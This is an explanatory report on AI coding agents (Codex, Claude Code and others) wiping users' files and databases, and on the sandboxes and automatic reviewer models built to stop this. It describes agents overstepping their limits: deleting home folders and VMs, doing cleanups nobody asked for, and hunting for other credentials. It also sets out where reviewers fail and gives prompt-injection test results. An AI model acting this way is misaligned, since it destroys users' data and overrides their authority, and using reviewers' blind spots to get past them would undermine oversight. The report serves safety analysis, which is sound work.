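According to a reply in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, version 2.1.1 of Google's Antigravity, released on June 22, 2026, included security fixes and made the agent ask before accessing certain sensitive folders in strict mode. A November 2026 Google tutorial describes a security setting for each project that lets users choose to review every terminal command and file access first. This option would have given the owner of the D: drive a chance to stop the deletion, but only if they had chosen it and understood the command. The tutorial doesn't give a default for the sandbox,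 but *Antigravity CLI docs, condensed*, a third-party digest, lists it as off by default in the command-line version.

### Building a sandbox for Windows

On Windows, most of the sandboxes above depend on WSL2, because Windows has no single feature that does the job of Seatbelt or bubblewrap (InfoQ, *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents*, 2026). OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox for Codex. The engineer Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex had no Windows sandbox in September 2025, so users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or switch to full access.

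OpenAI first considered three tools built into Windows, including AppContainer and Windows Sandbox. AppContainer strongly isolates apps when the access they need is known in advance, but a coding agent may need to run almost any program on the computer. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual desktop, which would have kept the agent away from the user's real files and tools, which it needs. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

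The third option was Windows integrity labels, which assign trust levels to files and processes. A low-trust process can't write to a file with a higher level. OpenAI could have run the agent's commands at the low level and given the workspace the same level, but then every other low-trust program on the computer could have written to the workspace too.

Google chose integrity labels for Gemini CLI's native Windows sandbox anyway. Google warns that files keep their low label after the session ends until someone resets it by hand. Antigravity appears to have used AppContainer. In *[CRITICAL][BUG] Gemini in Sandbox Fails to Run or Acess env Variables*, a Windows 11 user blames the sandbox in version 2.0.4 for leaving behind AppContainer identities that eventually stopped Discord and other apps from starting. This is one user's diagnosis, but it suggests OpenAI had reason to be wary.

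OpenAI's first prototype didn't need administrator rights. It relied on the security identifiers that Windows uses to decide who may do what with a file. OpenAI created an identifier called `sandbox-write`, which belonged to no real person, and gave it permission to write and delete in the workspace. It then ran the agent's commands with a restricted token, a kind of identity badge that makes Windows perform two checks before any write:

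1. The account running the command must have permission to change the file.
2. At least one identifier on the token's restricted list must have permission too. The list contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session and the built-in group Everyone.

A command that tries to delete a spreadsheet in the user's Documents folder passes the first check because the user owns the file. It normally fails the second because the listed identifiers don't have permission to write there. A command that deletes a file in the workspace passes both. OpenAI explicitly denied `sandbox-write` access to `.git` and Codex's own settings. Because the list includes Everyone, a sandboxed command may also be able to write to any folder that lets Everyone write to it.

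The prototype was much worse at blocking network access. Without administrator rights, OpenAI couldn't set up suitable rules in Windows Firewall. Instead, it changed settings that many programs read before going online, so that their traffic went to an address where nothing was listening. This usually stopped Git and common download tools, but a program that didn't use those settings could still connect.

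A firewall rule had to apply only to the agent's commands. Windows couldn't match a rule to the `sandbox-write` identifier, and a rule against `python.exe` would have blocked all the user's Python programs. OpenAI therefore accepted the need for administrator rights and created two Windows accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. Codex runs each command under one of them, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account.

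Using separate accounts created more work. One Windows user normally can't read another's personal folder, so the setup program has to give the new accounts permission to read the user's files and common program folders. Codex also needs a small helper program, already running under the sandbox account, to start each command with its restricted token. The setup needs administrator approval, but Codex can then run with ordinary rights. OpenAI's June 2026 guide still offers both designs, called "unelevated" and "elevated".

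### The Codex for Windows reports of March 2026

In March 2026, Windows users reported on OpenAI's forum that Codex had deleted files outside their projects. Someone replying in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* mentioned a 370 GB loss and suggested that the user had Full Access on. Another user asked Codex to move a cache from the C: drive to D: and lost almost everything on D:, about 700 GB. A third, working in full access, asked Codex to clean up a repository and lost one small folder outside it.

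Wiesen doesn't mention these reports. Wiesen attributes the decision to build the sandbox to the choice users faced in September 2025, six months earlier, and the redesign to the network. Both designs limit file changes with the same kind of restricted token, so the move to separate accounts wasn't meant to fix accidental deletion. Neither design would have helped a user in full access mode. Still, the earlier lack of a sandbox may have contributed, since it gave Windows users a strong reason to get used to that mode.

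In one Codex case, it is unclear whether a sandbox would have prevented the loss. A user asked Codex to move a project and then found that other files in the surrounding folder, `X:\Nekolyst Projects`, had disappeared. The posted command has nested quotation marks around a path that contains spaces, so the quoting problem that Cursor had on Windows is a plausible explanation here too. The user didn't say which folder was the workspace. A sandbox would have allowed the deletion if the workspace was the surrounding folder, but a working sandbox should normally have refused it if the workspace was only the project.

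Another poster argued that warnings weren't enough and asked for protections including a strict project boundary by default, confirmation before deleting whole folders, and sending deleted files to the Recycle Bin. OpenAI already describes the boundary as Codex's default. The Recycle Bin could save files deleted inside the workspace, which the boundary doesn't protect.

A later report in the thread doesn't fit the pattern. On September 22, 2026, a Mac's Documents folder lost its contents, the same day the Mac's owner first installed and used the Codex app. The poster, a friend of the owner, says that the sandbox was on and limited to a new folder, and that the log contains no command deleting anything else in Documents. The Trash changed five seconds before the app started its first conversation. The poster suspects the app's own setup. The timing makes that worth investigating, but it could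 be a coincidence. A sandbox around the agent's commands wouldn't stop the app itself from deleting files.

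## A second model that reviews risky commands

Even with a sandbox, someone has to decide which commands may run outside it and what the agent may destroy inside it. Until 2026, makers mostly left this to the user. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer automatic reviewers that can make those decisions instead. Both companies argue that many users had stopped reading permission prompts or had found ways to avoid them.

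### How often users approve

Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from the 93% the company gave in May. The refusal rate had therefore fallen by more than half. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have been proposing better commands.

Anthropic thinks many users approve commands by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people may reject a harmless plan if they'd prefer a different design, but they have little reason to refuse a harmless command.

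The ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in full-access mode, with the prompts switched off. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Nearly half of active terminal users had written their own allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules allowed any Python or Node.js program to run, which permits almost everything.

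OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always let Codex start a second copy of itself in full-access mode.

### The incidents behind auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Claude Code users on its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a safer alternative to full access for people who want to start a long task and walk away.

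Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted git branches on a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to run migrations, scripts that change a database's structure, against a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but took a step the user hadn't intended.

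This safeguard has a clearer link to destructive incidents than any other Claude Code safeguard described so far. But those incidents happened inside Anthropic, and in its explanation the company didn't mention the customers whose machines Claude Code had wiped.

In one example adapted from the log, an agent ran into a login error and, without asking, began searching settings files for other tokens it could use. A month after Anthropic published that example, a Cursor agent at PocketOS did much the same thing and deleted the company's production database. That agent used a Claude model but ran in Cursor's harness, so Claude Code's auto mode didn't review the request.

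### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules, except very broad allow rules. It then approves read-only actions and most edits to files in the workspace. The reviewer checks nearly everything else, including most shell commands and edits outside the workspace.

The reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried including this material, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls let the fewest harmful actions through, but it blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

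The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token and is told to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the model flags an action, it reviews the same material again, this time with instructions to reason carefully before deciding. This second stage is slower and uses more compute, but few actions reach it.

Suppose a user types "clean up old branches", and the agent lists the branches on the team's server, picks the ones whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them.

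1. The command changes something outside the workspace, so the harness sends it to the reviewer.
2. The first stage flags it as a deletion on a shared server.
3. The second stage compares the deletion with the user's words. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The reviewer refuses.
4. The harness passes the refusal back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. The agent might delete only local branches, or ask the user what they meant.

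The user can find the blocked action in a list and approve it for another try. They can also give permission in the conversation, but according to Anthropic, they have to be specific. Saying "you can force-push" leaves the block in place, while naming the branch can clear it. (A force-push overwrites the shared history on a server with the agent's version.)

After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is available to ask, as may happen in an unattended run, it now drops the action and lets the agent continue. In March, it ended the run instead. The new behavior is more convenient but gives an overeager agent more chances to try risky commands.

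Several of the reviewer's current rules address the kinds of loss described earlier. By default, the reviewer blocks production migrations, commands that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, and git commands that would discard uncommitted work. Before such a git command, the harness runs `git status` and shows the reviewer whether there is uncommitted work. The reviewer also blocks a command that force-deletes a folder if the command identifies the folder only by a variable whose value the reviewer doesn't have. The agent can retry with the full path written out.

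Auto mode also fits well with Claude Code's checkpoints, because most of the edits that skip review are ones that a rewind can undo.

### How many harmful actions get through

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions before releasing it. Two of the sets, ordinary actions and overeager ones, came from its employees' real sessions. An employee had refused each overeager action, or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

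| Test set | Number of actions | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Harmful actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Harmful actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts mistaken refusals from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, which makes auto mode far less annoying. It also makes auto mode noticeably less safe, because it allows overeager actions that the first stage had caught. The tradeoff is probably right, since many users would go back to full-access mode if the reviewer refused one harmless action in twelve.

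Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer treated this as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

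An independent test focused on this weakness and got a much worse result. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the task weren't. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the reviewer never received. Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, it missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Auto mode did especially badly on clean-up tasks, where it missed 93%. Agents often edited files directly when their usual command-line tool was unavailable. A checkpoint could restore an edited file, but it couldn't reverse what another system had done after reading it.

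Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to the different workload. That seems right, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. Still, vague requests to tidy up are common in real work, and one came just before Claude Code wiped a user's Mac. The test also dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has added many rules since.

### The new default and the study of 1,053 testers

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from August 14. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some saw a one-time prompt about switching. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Non-interactive runs, programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK and sessions at organisations using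 the company's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode.

Anthropic supported the change with a controlled study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

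The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Showing every command to both people and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode stopped alone. People caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so in this study they were a poor backup.

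The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. This is good evidence for approval fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain the testers' results, because even early on they approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

Low stakes may also be part of the reason. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a mistaken approval had no consequences for them. Some may have assumed, correctly, that the test environment contained nothing worth protecting. Someone responsible for their company's only database would probably read more carefully, but people would have to do more than six times as well to match auto mode.

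The commands may also have been easier for the reviewer to judge because they were clearly dangerous. Auto mode's known weakness is deciding whether a vague request covers a dangerous step, so its 89% result doesn't show that Anthropic had solved the "clean up the PR" problem. Anthropic also commissioned the study while it was preparing to make auto mode the default.

The other evidence is more mixed. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never had access to some of the attacks in the test, so the improvement probably wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared. But the attacks were much more malicious than ordinary mistakes.

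Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are small groups of programs running on a cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Three examples aren't enough to estimate how often auto mode stops destructive actions.

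At the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a refusal. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But mistaken refusals could produce the same figure. If auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions will include at least one refusal. One Gusto engineer did say the few refusals he had seen made sense.

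### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. When it is on, a separate Codex agent, rather than the user, answers requests to go beyond the sandbox. Cursor also has a mode called Auto-review.

OpenAI's reasons are similar to Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval prompts lead users to grant full access, set overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't understand. They don't cite an incident of Codex destroying a user's work.

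They illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 actions ran inside the sandbox, with no review.
- The other 720 needed to leave the sandbox. In manual mode, each would have interrupted the user.
- Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

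The user therefore faced three interruptions instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction. This is in line with OpenAI's general estimate of roughly 200-fold.

Although the snapshot is strong evidence of convenience, it provides almost no evidence of safety. It doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, whether any of the seven refused actions was dangerous, or how many of the 9,280 unreviewed actions damaged files in the workspace.

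To test safety, OpenAI used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included irreversible operations, unintended data transfers and changes that weakened security.

Another test covered actions prompted by an attacker's hidden instructions. Auto-review refused 99.3% of attempts to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. The rate dropped to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed. That may be reasonable, but how serious a deletion is depends a lot on whether the owner has another copy.

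### Where the two designs differ

Auto-review doesn't run for actions the sandbox already allows. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as a change of reviewer that leaves the sandbox's limits the same. Auto mode doesn't depend on a sandbox, and Claude Code's sandbox is off by default.

Suppose Ana's shop project has an untracked folder, `photos`, with the only copies of her product pictures. The agent decides the folder is clutter and runs `rm -rf photos`. In Codex, the folder is inside the workspace, so the sandbox permits the deletion without sending it to Auto-review. In Claude Code's auto mode, the command goes to the reviewer. The reviewer should block it because the files existed before the session and Ana didn't ask the agent to delete them, but it might make the wrong decision.

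If the pictures are in Ana's home folder instead, Codex protects them better. Its sandbox blocks a command that would reach them by accident, perhaps because of a stray space. The pictures are in danger only if the agent then asks to run the command outside the sandbox and the reviewer agrees. In Claude Code with its default settings, a single wrong decision by the reviewer puts them in danger.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
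|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the workspace | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and some calls to outside tools |
| Shell deletion inside the workspace | Usually reviewed | Not reviewed if the sandbox allows it |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the tools' output |
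| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Default | On since August 2026 | Off in May 2026, with the user as reviewer |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic actions |

The two miss rates in the last row don't show which reviewer is better, because the companies tested them on different cases.

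The companies also disagree about what a reviewer should read. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 4127, Codex's reviewer can check the earlier output to see whether that job belongs to the user. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see that output, so it can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding the output prevents any misleading text in it from influencing the reviewer.

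A user of OpenAI's Codex can approve a refused action for one retry, but Codex still sends the retry to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare both products, though only on attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no reviewer, so most of the gap came from the models rather than the reviewers. Auto-review helped GPT-5.6 Sol, against which attacks succeeded 19% of the time in full-access mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

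### Is a fallible reviewer good enough?

An obvious objection is that a model's judgment can't guarantee safety. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Willison accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

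If an agent attempts four dangerous actions and the reviewer has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is slightly more than half. A sandbox that blocks writes to the Documents folder keeps blocking them however many times the agent tries.

Neither vendor disputes this. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system ever to provide firm guarantees. But they argue that users who find the approval prompts unbearable will turn them off or approve them unread, and that a reviewer that catches most harmful actions is much better than either.

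That reply is convincing for the quarter of sessions that began with no prompts, but less so for careful users. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt, and said it was mainly for people who would otherwise skip permissions. Five months later, it became the default for careful users too. Anthropic justifies this by saying that the typical user isn't very careful, which the tester study supports, within its limits. People who do read every prompt can switch back to Manual mode, and probably should for work they can't risk losing.

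The defaults are harder to defend. In May, Anthropic described auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", but Claude Code now has the reviewer on and the sandbox off by default. Auto-review's users keep the sandbox but have to turn on the reviewer themselves.

Some companies in Vorwerck's article add their own, firmer limits. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use deny rules to ban the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletions, and let auto mode handle the rest. At Gusto, the engineer Chad Kunsman switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and checks each tool call by hand. Anthropic also recommends manual review for high-stakes production changes. The tester study doesn't show that people review commands well, but someone who chooses to check a few commands on a live system is likely to pay more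 attention than a paid tester at the fiftieth prompt.

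## The Codex home-directory deletions of July 2026 and OpenAI's fixes

By July 2026, Codex had a sandbox that was on by default and an automatic reviewer that users could turn on. That month, Codex deleted almost every file on one user's Mac because the user was running it in full-access mode with neither protection. OpenAI said Codex shouldn't have done this even in that mode, and changed the product.

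### Three reports in a week

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Within a week, three people had reported on X that Sol, the most capable of the models, had destroyed their files or data. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes all three reports.

The technology investor Matt Shumer said Sol had deleted "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. His screenshot showed the agent running `rm -rf`, and he acknowledged using full-access mode. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later contacted him and offered help.

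A few days after Shumer's post, the Brazilian developer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted his entire production database. In his screenshot, the agent said it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which emptied the database's tables. *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes his complaint that this had never happened to him with any other model.

The developer Joey Kudish said Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't asked for. Sol passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered from backups and said Sol needed to be "toned down".

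In *Пользователи GPT-5.6 столкнулись с удалением личных файлов и баз данных*, Antipov (2026) writes that Shumer and Lemos had both given the agent full access. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan (2026) says the same of every reported case, but Ticong's account of Kudish's loss doesn't mention his settings.

### How the home folder was lost

On July 16, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, posted an explanation, which Willison (2026) reprinted the same day. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when the user had turned on full-access mode and was running Codex without a sandbox or Auto-review. In these cases, the model tried to change the `HOME` variable to point to a temporary folder, then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

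`HOME` is an environment variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, where many programs keep their settings and other files. Developers sometimes point it at an empty folder while testing a program, so that the test neither uses nor changes their real settings. The model may have been taking the same precaution.

Sottiaux's post didn't include the commands. The sequence below is an illustration of how the mistake can happen, not a record of anyone's session. Suppose the agent is testing the online shop that Ana keeps in her home folder, `/home/ana`:

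```
mkdir /tmp/test-home
HOME=/tmp/test-home npm test
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

1. The first line creates a temporary folder.
2. The second runs the shop's tests with `HOME` set to that folder. In the shell, a value written in front of a command in this way applies to that command only.
3. The third is meant to remove the temporary folder. But `HOME` has its usual value again, so the shell replaces `$HOME` with `/home/ana`, and `rm` starts deleting Ana's files.

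The agent could also have used `export HOME=/tmp/test-home`, which lasts until the shell closes. If the harness then runs the cleanup in a new shell, `HOME` has its original value again, and the result is the same.

Full-access mode removes two protections against a command like `rm -rf "$HOME"`. Codex doesn't show a permission prompt, which would give a developer a good chance of stopping the command. Auto-review also normally has nothing to review, because the sandbox is off.

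The files were lost when the model deleted the folder that the `$HOME` variable named. Some press coverage confused this with clearing the variable, which deletes no files. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, for example, describes the model as accidentally clearing `$HOME`.

### Which losses this explains

Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's loss well. Shumer was using full-access mode, the agent ran `rm -rf`, and most of a Mac user's files are in the home folder. Techzine also applies the explanation to his case, though the statement as Willison reprinted it doesn't name anyone.

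The explanation only partly fits Kudish's case. His files were also in the home directory, but he described one agent passing a bad path to another. That could have happened if the path depended on a changed `HOME` and the subagent was still using the original value. This is a guess, though, and a truncated path would have done the same damage. The explanation also doesn't address Kudish's main complaint, that he hadn't asked for a cleanup.

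Lemos's loss had a different cause, unrelated to the value of `HOME`. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, often including its database, and many of them empty the tables first so that old records can't affect the results. This is routine on a development database, but on a production database it deletes customers' records. Separating development and production databases, as Replit did after Jason Lemkin's loss, would have helped Lemos.

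News reports often conflated the cases. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), quoting InfoWorld, presents the `HOME` explanation as OpenAI's response to the loss of both Shumer's files and Lemos's database. A reader could conclude that OpenAI had found the cause of both, but Sottiaux had said only what "most commonly" happened.

### What OpenAI had reported before the release

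OpenAI had warned about destructive behavior in Sol before any of the three posts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the models' risks published on release day, found that Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI had published a preview version of the card in June, while access was limited. In *GPT-5.6*, written before he could try the model, Zvi picked out an "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions" from that card.

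To measure the change, OpenAI took the openings of real coding sessions by its staff and had both models continue them. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so the models' actions had no real effects. A monitor then graded the final turn of each session from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or switching off monitoring systems. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI hadn't observed Sol taking any.

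Sol took more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5 in this simulation, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings was part of the cause, and found that prompts urging the model to persist could make the problem worse. It said the absolute rates remained low.

Vaughan puts the rates at 0.003% for GPT-5.5 and 0.019% for Sol, a sixfold increase. These rates don't support Vaughan's claim that someone whose agent takes thousands of actions a day should expect a destructive one within a working week, because Level 3 covers much more than deletion and OpenAI graded whole turns, each of which can contain many actions. OpenAI also cautioned that the results are a better guide to risk inside the company than to risk for its customers, who use the model differently.

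In the card's most relevant example, which came from that internal monitoring, a user had authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed the processes running on them and force-removed extra working copies of projects. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might have been lost, and stopped when the user objected.

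Antipov says the card described test scenarios, not confirmed actions on real systems. That's true of the simulation but not of this example, in which an employee may have lost work.

Another test in the card measured whether models could finish coding tasks without overwriting a user's own changes.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
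| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. Sol's corresponding failure score is about 40% higher, at 0.17 compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful about overwriting. For GPT-5.6, it relied on training instead, so that the model could work more independently.

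So did the card predict what happened to Shumer? Vaughan thinks it did, but I'd separate two kinds of error here.

In the incidents involving the virtual machines and Kudish's unrequested cleanup, a model assumed permission that nobody had given. In the `HOME` case, the model was allowed to remove a temporary folder but deleted the wrong one. The card mentions carelessness with destructive actions, but it mostly describes a model that exceeds its permissions. It advises users to supervise the agent during long tasks, which would have helped in the `HOME` case only if the user had been quick enough to stop `rm` partway through.

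### The fixes, tested against the sequence

In his July statement, Sottiaux promised an updated developer message, more guidance towards safer permission modes, and additional safeguards in the harness. The developer message contains instructions that the harness gives the model along with the user's request. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported the update to this message as a change to the developer documentation, which would have been a much weaker measure because the model wouldn't necessarily read the documentation.

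Two secondhand summaries describe the fixes OpenAI made in August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and more safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on The Decoder, says that Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it, and that users can no longer enter full-access mode unintentionally.

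| Change | Ana's home folder | Lemos's database |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to reuse `HOME` | Safe if the model complies | No effect |
| Guidance towards safer modes | Safe if the user switches to the sandbox | Probably safe, since the sandbox blocks network access by default |
| Checks on deletion commands | Probably safe | No effect |
| No accidental full access | Helps only if Ana hadn't chosen the mode | Helps only if Lemos hadn't chosen the mode |
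| Safety training | Less likely to be deleted | Possibly less likely to be deleted |

The instruction addresses the cause directly. If the agent keeps the temporary folder's location in a separate variable, such as `TEST_HOME`, it can clean up with `rm -rf "$TEST_HOME"`. If a new shell loses that variable, the command receives an empty name and deletes nothing. This leaves the temporary folder behind, whereas the agent's old habit led to the loss of the home folder when the value was forgotten.

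But it is still an instruction, and a model can fail to follow it, as Replit's agent failed to follow Lemkin's code freeze. The instruction also partly reverses OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6 without extra cautionary prompting. The older prompts were about overwriting users' changes, and nobody has shown that they would have prevented the `HOME` mistake.

*Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a case from August 4 in which a Windows user asked Codex to look through records of earlier sessions. Codex wrote a command that ran one of the record files as a program instead of reading it. The file began with Codex's own instructions, which included a warning never to run `rm -rf $HOME`. The warning put that command between backticks, which programmers use to mark code in text. The Bash shell treats text between backticks as a command to run, so it ran this one and deleted the user's home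 directory.

Vaughan doesn't date the warning, so it may predate the July changes. The warning had put a working copy of the forbidden command on the user's disk, which describing the command in words would have avoided. Vaughan also says the mistake bypassed the sandbox, but a working sandbox should have confined that Bash process too.

Codex version 0.144.5, released on the day of Sottiaux's statement, recognized more forms of forced `rm` and gave clearer reasons for refusing them. Vaughan links the update to the deletions, which the timing makes likely. He also says that Codex's detector already recognized `rm -rf` before the update and blocked dangerous commands whatever the user's approval settings. But Shumer's screenshot showed `rm -rf` running, so this account must be incomplete. Perhaps the detector didn't apply in full-access mode, or didn't recognize the exact command.

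The August check sounds better because it covers what a command would delete, not just how the command is worded. In Ana's case, the harness would have to work out that `$HOME` means `/home/ana` at the moment `rm` runs, and then refuse the deletion. Claude Code already makes a similar check on deletions of the home folder, even in full-access mode. Neither summary explains how Codex finds the target, which determines which deletions it can catch. If it examines the command before the shell runs it, it could miss a deletion inside a script. It could also miss the August 4 deletion, in which Codex's command named a record file that contained the `rm`.

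Lemos's tests emptied tables through a database connection without deleting the database's files, so no check on file deletions would have protected him.

The sandbox would have saved Ana's files outside the project, but getting people to use it is the hard part. A Windows user in the earlier thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* had turned on full access because Codex couldn't create files in the sandbox without running Python scripts. Fixing file creation in the sandbox would have solved that user's problem, but a reminder that full access is dangerous wouldn't have.

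Sottiaux also recommended Auto-review, saying it checks for high-risk actions like these and rejects them. It usually does, but in an April case that Vaughan describes, Codex treated a rewrite of a project in another programming language as finished enough to clean up, and Auto-review approved the `rm -rf` that deleted the project. Vaughan blames Sol, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. On July 13, days after Sol's launch, OpenAI had to roll back an update that had changed Auto-review's policy and how it received requests.

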